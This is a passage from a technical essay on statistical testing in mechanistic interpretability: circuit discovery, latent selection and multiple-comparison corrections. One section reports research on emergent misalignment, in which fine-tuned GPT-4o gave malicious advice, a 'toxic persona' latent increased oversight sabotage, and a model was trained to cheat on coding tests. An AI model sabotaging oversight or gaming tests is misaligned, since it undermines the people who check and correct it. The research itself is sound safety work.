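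The time null searches take depends on the algorithm. Shi and colleagues' software evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. At 100 circuits a minute, an ACDC run that tries all 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small takes over five hours. Nineteen null runs, the fewest that allow a p-value of 0.05, would take about four days, and 99 would take about three weeks. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. With EAP, 99 null searches would need about 300 passes over the prompts, a few times as many as scoring 100 random circuits.

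Search effects are harder to correct for in circuits that people found by hand. The indirect-object circuit came from a long series of experiments in which each result suggested the next, and nobody can rerun those decisions on a reset network. A researcher could run an automated search for the same task instead, but the p-value would apply only to the circuit which that search found.

### Faithful circuits that work differently from the model

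Even a properly corrected test shows only that a circuit's faithfulness is better than chance. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a three-edge circuit that picks the right name in 86.7% of indirect-object prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The circuit runs from the input through the first MLP to one attention head, and then to the output. They found it by searching every subset of an 11-edge circuit.

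That head is one of GPT-2's *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no input that could direct its attention, so it presumably attends to all the words equally and suppresses the name that occurs twice, which in this task is always the wrong answer. In the intact model, the head attends mostly to the correct name and makes it less likely to be chosen. The circuit scores far above chance. If this explanation is right, it would also do so on new prompts, but it solves the task differently from the model.

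The worse of two circuits can also get the better faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits returned by four discovery methods. It scored each circuit by its KL divergence on 100 prompts, then checked how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 others. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the second check. Many of these errors may be minor. A related experiment in the paper compared equal-sized circuits, made by randomly swapping components of published circuits for others, on four language-model tasks. With replacement signals from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit was worse by an average of only 1 to 4 percentage points. With zeros as replacements, the worse greater-than circuit scored better in 53% of pairs, close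 to chance, and the average loss was 26 points.

The choice of replacement for missing signals can change which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes compiled transformers that have one correct circuit when missing signals are replaced with zeros and another when they are replaced with signals from other prompts. Three discovery algorithms recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they used the matching replacement. A researcher who tries both replacements and reports the better result has widened the search, so the null runs should also try both and keep the better result.

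### How much a circuit changes with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much discovered circuits vary. They used EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between the normal and the corrupted input. For GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and reran the entire discovery procedure each time. They also tried paraphrases and new prompts from the same source. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

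| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561 and about 88% at 0.79. Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. The averages may not be comparable. For example, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of their three tasks. On that task, circuits in one of the Llama models differed from the model about 75% of the time.

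Part of the variation arises because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the faster EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. A strong edge will then be selected nearly every time, while edges near the cutoff will be selected only some of the time. The Jaccard index counts both kinds equally, so a circuit with a stable core can still have a low score.

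The settings mattered even more than the prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits from seven configurations were compared with the most central of the seven. The overlap index fell as low as 0.086 for greater-than and 0.071 for indirect objects. These circuits are tiny, however, and the 0.071 comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. All seven indirect-object circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work well. The greater-than result is more worrying, because a 10-edge and a 28-edge circuit shared only three edges, yet both disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts.

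Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a useful check on whether the particular edges can be trusted, but it isn't a significance test, because an algorithm that always selects the same edges, whatever the task, would produce perfectly stable circuits.

### Different edges, same behaviour

If a network has several ways to perform a task, a search may return different circuits that are all valid. Conmy and colleagues built a small network in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output, and ACDC always removed the first head it visited and kept the second. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found that ACDC returned substantially different indirect-object circuits when they changed the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. They also found that EAP's circuits changed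 when they replaced the names in the prompts.

Chen and colleagues also searched for alternative circuits by penalising edges that an earlier circuit had used. They found two indirect-object circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both answered every prompt correctly but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. This overlap is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, though they describe it as close to chance.

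They then ran the search 20 times from different random starting points, without the penalty. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 20 appeared in all 20 circuits. This is evidence for a common core, although Chen and colleagues take it as evidence against one. Each circuit contained about 3% of the network's edges, so if the circuits were unrelated, we would expect effectively no edges to appear in all 20. Some edges are clearly much more important than others, but most of each circuit is interchangeable.

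In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a copying task, in which the model has to repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran ACDC three times per condition in five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but this is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because circuits also differed between runs under the same condition and the edges specific to one condition also helped in the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have missed a small specialisation, since they could not reliably detect accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

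The results also depend on what counts as part of a circuit. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the algorithm had removed. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A comparison with random circuits therefore has to apply the same rule to the random circuits and the discovered one.

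### Circuits for single prompts

Some of the variation between circuits reflects real differences between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces each prompt's circuit from a single run of the model. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, looking for the *signals* that make each attention head attend where it does. A signal is a component's output along one direction.

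When grouped by similarity, GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the indirect object came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, the clusters followed the wording of the prompt instead. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they excluded the three edges of their smallest circuit from the search, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full set of indirect-object prompts, but it still found good circuits for each name order separately. A single circuit for the whole task may therefore combine several mechanisms. Splitting the prompts can separate these mechanisms, but each split adds another search and leaves fewer prompts per search.

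Franco and colleagues control the false discovery rate at 5% for verbal descriptions of the signals, not for the circuits. As in auto-interpretability scoring, a language model writes the descriptions. A description passes if a judge, also a language model, accepts it more often for texts where the signal is strong than for random texts. The pass rate was 63% of 13,406 descriptions in GPT-2 small, 50% of 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 31% of 22,223 in Gemma-2-2B. For GPT-2, about 420 of the 8,400 accepted descriptions could be false discoveries. The null is also lenient, since a vague description only has to fit the selected texts better than random ones. The procedure provides no error rate for the edges of a circuit or for the clusters.

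The clusters are distinct enough that a formal test would probably confirm them, but the evidence for another of the paper's results is weaker. In a multilingual model, circuits for the same task differed more between less closely related languages, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of linguistic distance. These correlations come from only four languages, which form six pairs. Four languages can be shuffled in 24 ways, so the smallest p-value a permutation test could give is 0.042, before any correction for trying two measures. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

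## Features chosen to change a model's behaviour

Safety researchers often look for latents that they can use to change what a model does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran one of the largest searches of this kind in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wanted to explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The OpenAI team got the same result with incorrect advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

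### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the original model with nine versions they had made misaligned, eight with obviously wrong advice and one with insecure code. The comparison used 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The search had four stages.

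1. They calculated how much each latent's average activation on the 44 prompts rose after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest rise.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and took the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The ten latents that produced the most misalignment formed the final set.
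4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction with each of the ten, which reduced the misalignment.

The latents are numbered by their rank in the first stage. Latent 10 had the strongest steering effect. It was named the "toxic persona" because it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. GPT-4o steered with this latent answers like a cartoon villain. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

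The rise in activation was only a rough guide to the effect of steering. None of the nine latents that rose most reached the final ten, whose ranks run from 10 to 573 and average 229. If rise in activation and steering effect were unrelated among the 1,000, the average would be about 500, with a standard error of about 90. The ranking therefore helped, but some latents below rank 1,000 may also have strong effects. The first stage also ignored latents that became less active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, studied the latents whose activation had fallen most and found several, related to helpful assistants, that make answers more aligned.

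### Which tests used new data

All four stages used the same 44 prompts. The paper reports the same misalignment scores that were used to select the ten latents, so those scores are subject to the winner's curse. Trying 15 strengths probably adds little to this, because Wang and colleagues chose the strength by coherence, not misalignment. The grader may also bias the selection, because a latent is more likely to be chosen if the grader wrongly marks its answers as misaligned. New prompts would not remove this error. As a safeguard, the researchers read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

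The fourth stage may be a test partly separate from the selection. The paper's general description of the method lists the reduction in misalignment as a criterion for choosing latents, but its detailed account of how the ten were chosen mentions only steering the original model. If that account is complete, the fourth stage did not affect the selection, but it still used the same prompts, and the same nine models that had supplied the ranking.

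The evidence for latent 10 is much stronger, because the researchers also tested it on data that had no part in choosing it.

- *New behaviours.* Steering GPT-4o with latent 10 made it more likely to sabotage oversight and to invent facts about events after its training. It did not make the model more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer.
- *New models.* A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but latent 10 was more active in it than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat.
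- *New training mixtures.* Latent 10 became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

For the other nine latents, the new evidence mostly concerns the ranking. Wang and colleagues repeated the first stage with 100 examples from each harmful training set instead of the 44 prompts. The four latents with the strongest steering effects all ranked in the top 100, and eight of the ten ranked in the top 1,000. A latent picked at random would reach the top 1,000 about once in 2,100 tries, so the rise in activation is clearly not specific to the 44 prompts. But this check used the same nine models and did not measure steering. They also steered with the latents on a broader set of 179 prompts, at least 135 of which were new, but the results combine the new prompts with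 the old ones.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports a similar search on four open-weight models. It also found features for sarcasm and for the personas that users adopt in jailbreak prompts. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models back to near their original rate of misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the method works beyond GPT-4o, but the 62% figure is probably inflated because it is the highest of many results.

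A researcher can avoid reusing the misaligned models by choosing the candidate before any of them exist. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this, and compares its interventions with random ones of the same rank, which act on the same number of directions.

### Why observation does not determine the effect

Wang and colleagues steered with every latent that they claimed could control misalignment. Many researchers instead rank latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour, and then use the top ones to change it. Guo, Li and Chen examine this practice in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

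They define *intervention attribution* as the first-order effect of an intervention on the model's output, averaged over prompts. The gradient ∇*F*(*h*) gives the rate at which the output *F* changes with each activation in *h*. If an intervention changes the activations by Δ(*h*), its attribution is

α = E[Δ(*h*) · ∇*F*(*h*)].

In steering, Δ is the same for every prompt. In ablation, it depends on how active the latent is, so it varies between prompts.

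A layer with only two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, shows why observing a model is not enough to predict the effect of changing an activation. Suppose both activations and the output are 0 on one prompt and 1 on another. Any network that computes *a*·*x*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*x*₂ fits these observations, whatever the value of *a*. A regression of the output on *x*₁ fits perfectly and predicts that raising *x*₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1. The true effect of raising *x*₁ alone by 1 is *a*, which could be 1, 0 or −5. More prompts on which *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal will not help. The researcher has to change *x*₁ alone or calculate the gradient to find *a*.

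Guo, Li and Chen prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the observed prompts do not differ, then correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their data, over 99.9% of a typical steering direction lay outside the span of the observed differences. This was almost inevitable because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, and the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A larger sample would cover more directions, but a regression could still be wrong if the output depends nonlinearly on the activations, because the slope between prompts would then differ from the slope at each prompt.

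Curvature can also make the attribution wrong. In one example, an activation *x* is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is *x*²/4. Ablation sets *x* to 0, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, so the average effect is −0.5. The regression predicts −0.5, but the attribution is −1. Attribution is therefore dependable for small interventions, but researchers have to measure the effect of large ones directly.

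### Predicted and measured effects

Guo, Li and Chen compared the two approaches on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one published autoencoder per model. The 11 tasks included naming capital cities, adding numbers and identifying indirect objects. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

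They chose one set of latents with a feature-importance method and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and another by taking the ten latents with the largest probe coefficients for each task. The probe regresses the output on a latent's score at the last token, so its coefficient predicts the effect of steering at that token. The table gives the range of the four models' median ratios.

| Latents chosen by | Probe's prediction divided by attribution | Same ratio in simulations with no true difference | Latent-task pairs with a significant difference |
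|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 22–36 | 4–15 | 227 of 756 |
| Probe coefficient | 130–400 | 33–100 | 177 of 380 |

The simulations are needed because noise alone can produce large ratios. If the true effect is tiny, a noisy coefficient will usually be many times larger, even when the probe is right on average. The observed ratios are two to five times higher than noise would explain, and none of the 20,000 simulations for any model produced a median as extreme as the observed one.

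The search effect can be roughly estimated from the same data. The published figures imply that the largest coefficients were about 3% to 20% larger on the prompts used to choose the latents than on the new prompts. Correcting for the search would remove that inflation but leave the coefficients over a hundred times larger than the effects of steering.

Attribution predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly. This mainly confirms that the gradients were correct, since a typical step changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. With steps as large as a latent's highest observed activation, the error was more than half the predicted effect for 4% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the model and the set of latents. With steps five times that size, the error was that large for 39% to 74% of the pairs.

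Gradients predicted the correct sign for 91% to 97% of single-latent ablations, while probes did so for only 17% to 35%. The probes score below chance because Guo, Li and Chen count a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there. Of the 548 pairs whose ablation had a non-negligible attribution, 213 involved a latent that was never active at the last token. In the 331 pairs for which the probe also predicted a non-negligible change, its sign matched the attribution's 217 times, or about two-thirds of the time. Probes that average over all tokens almost never predicted zero, but their sign still disagreed with the attribution's in 16% to 54% of pairs, depending on the model.

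### Testing the effect that the researcher claims

The gap also affects which latents a researcher would choose. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo, Li and Chen checked whether each score's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest response to steering, per unit of step. The table gives the number of correct choices for each score. Choosing at random would be right about 3.3 times out of 28.

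| Steering step | Attribution | Feature importance | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Latent's highest activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the highest activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

These attributions and responses come from the same prompts, so a second experiment chose sets of up to ten latents on four-fifths of the prompts and ablated them on the remaining fifth. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. Their average effects were also larger than those of the feature-importance sets in 23 combinations, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The winner's curse cannot explain these results, because the ablations used held-out prompts.

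A researcher can't infer the size of a steering effect from a correlation's significance level, even an exact one, so a claim that a latent changes the behaviour has to be tested directly, as Khera did with ablations. The finance methods can test effects as easily as correlations. The table for White's bootstrap would contain each latent's effect on each prompt instead of trading gains. Measuring millions of effects directly would take a lot of compute, but one backward pass through the model gives the steering attributions of every latent in a layer for a given prompt. A researcher could use these attributions for the search and then measure the selected latent's actual effect on new prompts. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) followed up the persona search with a method based on attribution.

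### What ablating one direction can show

Researchers often ablate the direction a probe finds and treat the drop in performance as a test of whether the model needs the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this test fails because the information usually survives the ablation. Suppose a layer has two equal activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the probe reads *x*₁. After *x*₁ is set to zero, a new probe can read the same information from *x*₂. The model's performance does not change if it uses *x*₂, but collapses if it uses *x*₁, even though the information is still there. Neither result shows whether the model could do the task without the information.

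Jiang trained five kinds of small four-layer network on three tasks. One task was *parity*, in which the network reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After ablating a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

A stronger test removes one direction, fits a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions are gone. Jiang deleted all these directions from the running network. On parity and on a task that tracks the order of three objects, deleting a single direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

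The random directions are an essential control. On the third task, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested, the procedure deleted 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. Deleting 100 random directions instead removed 31% to 64% of the accuracy above chance. Even this control may be too weak, because it matches the number of directions but not how much the activations vary along them. In one parity run, no linear probe could recover the answer after the deletion, yet the network performed as well as before. Either the network did not need the information at that layer, or it stored a copy that linear probes cannot detect.

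Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where an intervention will have the most effect. Jiang trained a larger network, Mamba-130M, on the bracket task. The probe was most accurate at layer 23, but ablating its direction there lowered performance by only 0.7 percentage points. The same kind of ablation at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points.

The persona results have a similar limit. Steering against any one of several latents can reduce misalignment, but this does not show that the misaligned models depend on that latent, because other directions may carry the same persona. To test for dependence, a researcher would have to remove the persona until no new probe could detect it, then check whether the misalignment remained.

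## A reality check and a deflation for one feature search

No published interpretability study appears to have used the reality check, the deflated Sharpe ratio or the probability of backtest overfitting by name. Carlson came closest, testing 12,005 latents with an adaptation of a later procedure by Romano and Wolf. But Carlson used the latents to compare people's written answers, not to support a claim about the model. An invented example can show how the finance methods would handle such a claim.

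Suppose a researcher wants to know which of an autoencoder's 32,768 latents responds to threats. The researcher makes 400 prompts, 200 with a threat and 200 without, by filling in each of 80 templates five times with different names and places. They then correlate each latent with whether the prompt contains a threat. The best latent has a correlation of 0.27. An unrelated latent's correlation would have a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05, so the best latent's score is *z* = 0.27/0.05 = 5.4 standard errors. All these numbers are made up.

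### Latents in place of trading rules

White's test starts from a table of gains, with one row for each day and one column for each trading rule. Here the rows are prompts and the columns are latents. Each entry has to be a quantity whose average is the effect that the researcher reports. For a correlation, the entry for latent *k* on prompt *i* is

*f*(*k*,*i*) = *x*(*k*,*i*) · *y*(*i*),

where *x* is the latent's activation minus its average over the prompts, divided by its standard deviation, and *y* is 1 for a threat and −1 otherwise. The average of these products over the 400 prompts is exactly the correlation. For a claim about ablation, the entry would be the change in the model's output on that prompt.

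| Search for a trading rule | Search for a latent |
|---|---|
| Trading rule | Latent |
| Trading day | Prompt |
| Run of consecutive days | Template |
| Gain over the benchmark on one day | Activation times label on one prompt, both standardised |
| Average gain | Correlation |
| Sharpe ratio | Average product divided by the products' standard deviation |
| Benchmark that earns nothing | Correlation of zero |
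| Rules tried | Latents that fire on at least one prompt |

The last row is easier to fill in for latents. Nikolopoulos (2026) objects in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* that the reality check and Hansen's test require the number of candidates, which an adaptive search often leaves implicit. But a researcher who scores every latent of one autoencoder once can count them.

### The reality check on 400 prompts

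The reality check becomes the following algorithm.

1. Compute the average product for every latent, and its standard error from the averages of the 80 templates. Divide one by the other to get each latent's score, and note the highest.
2. Draw 80 templates at random with replacement, and take all five prompts from each.
3. For every latent, average the products over the drawn prompts and subtract the latent's original average.
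4. Divide each result by the latent's standard error, and keep only the largest value across the latents.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as high as the observed best score.

White's 500 or 1,000 resamples would be too few to measure a p-value near 0.001. Ten thousand resamples of this table take about 130 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

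If the latents are independent, their scores are normal and the templates make no difference, we can calculate the best score expected by chance without a simulation. The best of 32,768 unrelated latents should score 4.14 on average, which is a correlation of 0.21 with 400 prompts, compared with 0.065 with Enkhbayar's 4,096 sentences. By chance, the best score exceeds 4.67, a correlation of 0.23, in one search out of twenty, so 4.67 is the 5% family-wise threshold. The top latent's score of 5.4 is well above this threshold. If that latent had been chosen in advance, its one-sided p-value would be about one in 30 million, and multiplying by 32,768 to correct for the search gives 0.001.

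These figures apply if the researcher would have reported only a positive correlation. If a strong negative one would also have counted, there are twice as many ways to get a reportable result, so the threshold rises to 4.81 and the p-value to 0.002.

The templates could change the conclusion. Suppose all five prompts from a template have the same label, and the latent responds partly to the template's wording, so the five products tend to be high or low together. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, the variance of the latent's average is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large, and the winner's score falls to 5.4/√1.4, or about 4.6. The corrected p-value is then 0.08. With a correlation of 0.25, the score is 3.8, which the best of 32,768 unrelated latents would beat in about nine searches out of ten. A researcher who draws prompts individually, rather than by template, would miss this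 and still report 0.001.

With only 80 templates, the standard errors are also uncertain. For normal data, this uncertainty raises the threshold from 4.67 to about 5.0. The algorithm above does not include the increase because, like Hansen's test, it reuses the original standard errors. Recomputing them in every resample, as Romano and Wolf prefer, would account for it.

The theory provides little assurance at this sample size. Carlson's theorems require (ln *pn*)^5/*n* to be small, where *p* is the number of latents (32,768) and *n* the number of texts (400), but here the ratio is about 3,000. *A High Dimensional Wild Bootstrap Max-Test* (2026) proposes a similar test of whether any of a large set of predictors matters. It requires only that ln *p* be small compared with √*n*. But ln *p* is 10.4 here, which is about half of √*n* (20) and more than the 8.9 that √*n* becomes if the 80 templates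 are the independent units.

### Latents that rarely fire

Many latents will fire on only one or two of the 400 prompts. The normal calculation treats their scores like any others, but they can't score highly in this search. A latent that fires once always scores close to 1 or −1. A latent that fires on *m* prompts has a correlation of at most √(*m*/(400 − *m*)), which it reaches if it fires equally strongly on all of them and they all contain threats. It has to fire on at least 21 prompts to reach the threshold of 4.67, and on at least 28 to reach a correlation of 0.27.

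The bootstrap can exceed this limit. Suppose for simplicity that the prompts are unrelated and the researcher draws them one at a time. If a latent fires on a single threat and a resample includes that prompt seven times, the latent's score after recentring is 7 − 1 = 6. A given prompt appears seven or more times in only one resample out of 12,000. But there are 200 threats, and if each has a latent that fires on it alone, the simulated maximum will reach 6 in about 1.7% of resamples. These latents could never have won, but they raise the winner's p-value from 0.001 to about 0.02.

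Recomputing the standard errors makes this much worse. Suppose a latent fires on only one prompt, which contains no threat. About 37% of resamples leave that prompt out. The latent then never fires, its standard error is almost zero, and its recentred score is about 20. With many such latents, nearly every simulated maximum would be at least that high, and no real latent could pass.

The simplest remedy is to drop every latent that fires on 20 prompts or fewer before looking at the labels. These latents could not have reached the threshold, and a filter that ignores the labels can't inflate the winning latent's score. The researcher can then safely recompute the standard errors for the rest. Another option is to shuffle the labels, as Robbani did in the search over attention heads. A latent that fires once then scores about 1 or −1 in every shuffle, as it would with the real labels. If all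 the prompts from a template have the same label, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole templates.

Rare latents are more misleading when the label is rare too. Suppose that only 20 of the 400 prompts contain threats. A latent that fires equally strongly on two of those 20 prompts and on no others has a correlation of 0.31 and a *z* of 6.2, which is higher than the winning latent's score in the original example. But two randomly chosen prompts both contain threats once in 420 tries. With a thousand such latents, two or three would score 6.2 by luck, and a researcher who ranked latents by correlation would choose one of them. Dividing by the standard error of the products prevents this. Nearly all of the latent's variation comes from two prompts, so its standard error is large and its score falls to 1.4.

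Other scores can favour rare latents even more. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes one that divides a token's frequency where the latent fires by its overall frequency. If the latent fires on every occurrence of a rare token, this ratio equals the number of positions examined divided by the number of times the latent fired, so a latent that fired once scores twice as high as one that fired twice.

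The wording of the prompts adds another source of error. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. Some latents that looked interpretable, mostly rare ones near the cutoff, stopped firing when a text was reworded without changing its meaning. Resampling the same 400 prompts can't reveal this. The researcher would have to add paraphrases and resample each prompt together with its paraphrases as one unit.

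### Why deflation rejects the same latent

The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado subtracts the best score expected by chance from the winner's score. For the invented search, this leaves 5.4 − 4.14 = 1.26, and a standard normal variable falls below 1.26 with probability 0.90. This is below the usual threshold of 0.95, so the latent fails this test even though it passed the reality check with a p-value of 0.001.

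The two methods test different null hypotheses. The reality check's null hypothesis is that no latent has a true correlation above zero. Deflation tests whether the winner's *true* correlation is above 0.21, the value that the best of 32,768 unrelated latents should reach by luck. To pass deflation's 0.95 cutoff, the winner has to score 4.14 + 1.645, or about 5.8. If no latent were related to threats, the best would score that high in about one search out of 8,500, so the cutoff is far stricter than a 5% test of "no effect anywhere".

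The stricter test misses more real effects. A latent with a true correlation of 0.25 would exceed the family-wise threshold of 4.67 in 63% of samples, but it would reach 5.8 in only 22%. The value 0.21 also has no special meaning as a correlation, because it depends on the number of prompts. With 4,096 prompts, the same method would test whether the true correlation is above 0.065. For most purposes, a researcher who wants to show that an effect is large enough to matter should choose the minimum size in advance.

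The March 2026 revision of the formula removes most of the disagreement. It divides by the standard deviation of the best score that chance alone would produce, which is only about 0.29 here, so the cutoff drops to about 4.6 and the winning feature passes easily.

Neither version gives the probability that the effect is real, and nor does the deflated Sharpe ratio for trading strategies. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) interprets its deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.40 as a 40% chance that the strategy's true ratio is above zero, and *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes the measure the same way. A value of 0.40 means only that the strategy's ratio was slightly below the best ratio expected from luck alone, which is compatible with a real but modest profit.

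Subtracting 0.21 from 0.27 and reporting a corrected correlation of 0.06 would also be a mistake. Suppose one latent truly responds to threats, and the researcher reports it only if it scores above 4.14 standard errors, which an unrelated latent reached by chance. If its true score is 5.1, its score will average 5.4 in the searches where it is reported. The winner's curse then accounts for only 0.3 standard errors, and the corrected correlation is about 0.255.

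Two inputs to the original formula need care with latents. One is the adjustment for skewness and kurtosis, which the figure of 0.90 leaves out. With the adjustment, a latent whose activations are roughly normal gets 0.92. One that fires equally strongly on 28 prompts, all of them threats, gets 0.995, because positive skewness lowers the standard error in the formula. The shape of the activations can therefore determine whether a latent passes, and that shape is estimated from 28 prompts.

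The other input is the variance of the scores across candidates, all of which the formula treats as luck. If weak responses to threats in many latents raise the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 1.2, the benchmark rises to 4.97 and the deflated value falls to 0.67. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, used the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio instead, because most of its 545 recorded trials had other kinds of score. With 139 test days, its benchmark was 0.26 per day, an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4. The theoretical variance is also the better choice for latents, since the benchmark is meant to represent luck.

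### Counting correlated latents

The calculations so far treat the latents as independent, but many latents in a wide autoencoder respond to nearly the same thing. In the simplest case, the latents form 4,096 groups of eight identical copies, so the effective number of trials is 4,096. The table shows how the results for a score of 5.4 depend on this number.

| Effective number of latents | Luck's expected best | 5% threshold | Corrected p-value | Deflated value |
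|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 4.14 | 4.67 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 3.64 | 4.22 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |
| 512 | 3.06 | 3.73 | 0.00002 | 0.99 |

The latent passes the family-wise test in every row. Deflation rejects the latent until the effective number drops to about 6,500 and then accepts it, so the result depends on a quantity that is hard to measure.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) also deflates by the effective number of trials rather than the total. *Systematic Asset Allocation* estimates that number by grouping similar strategies. Nikolopoulos instead squares the number of candidates and divides by the sum of the squared entries in their correlation matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal. This gives the right answer for independent candidates and for equal-sized groups of identical copies.

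For other patterns of correlation, the formula can give an effective number that is far too low. Suppose all 32,768 latents share a common component that accounts for a tenth of each one's variance, perhaps because they all fire more on longer prompts. Every correlation between latents is then 0.1, and the formula gives an effective number of 100. But the best score expected by chance falls only from 4.14 to 3.93, the value expected from about 13,000 independent latents. The correct deflated value is 0.93, while an effective number of 100 would give 0.998. Nikolopoulos warns that the effective number doesn't determine the best score for every pattern of correlations. The theorem concerns how fast the best score grows when the candidates form groups of closely related candidates.

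Estimating the correlations from 400 prompts can also make the effective number far too low. Even if the latents are independent, their sample correlations will not be exactly zero. Each squared correlation averages about 1/400, and the formula sums over a billion of them, so it would give an effective number of about 400 for 32,768 independent latents. Nikolopoulos reduces this error by shrinking the estimated correlations towards zero, but the result then depends on the amount of shrinkage.

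The reality check avoids the problem by resampling whole rows of the table. A researcher who still wants a deflated value can remove the rare latents and then use the average of the simulated maxima, instead of the formula, as the best result expected by chance.

### Choosing the latent on half of the prompts

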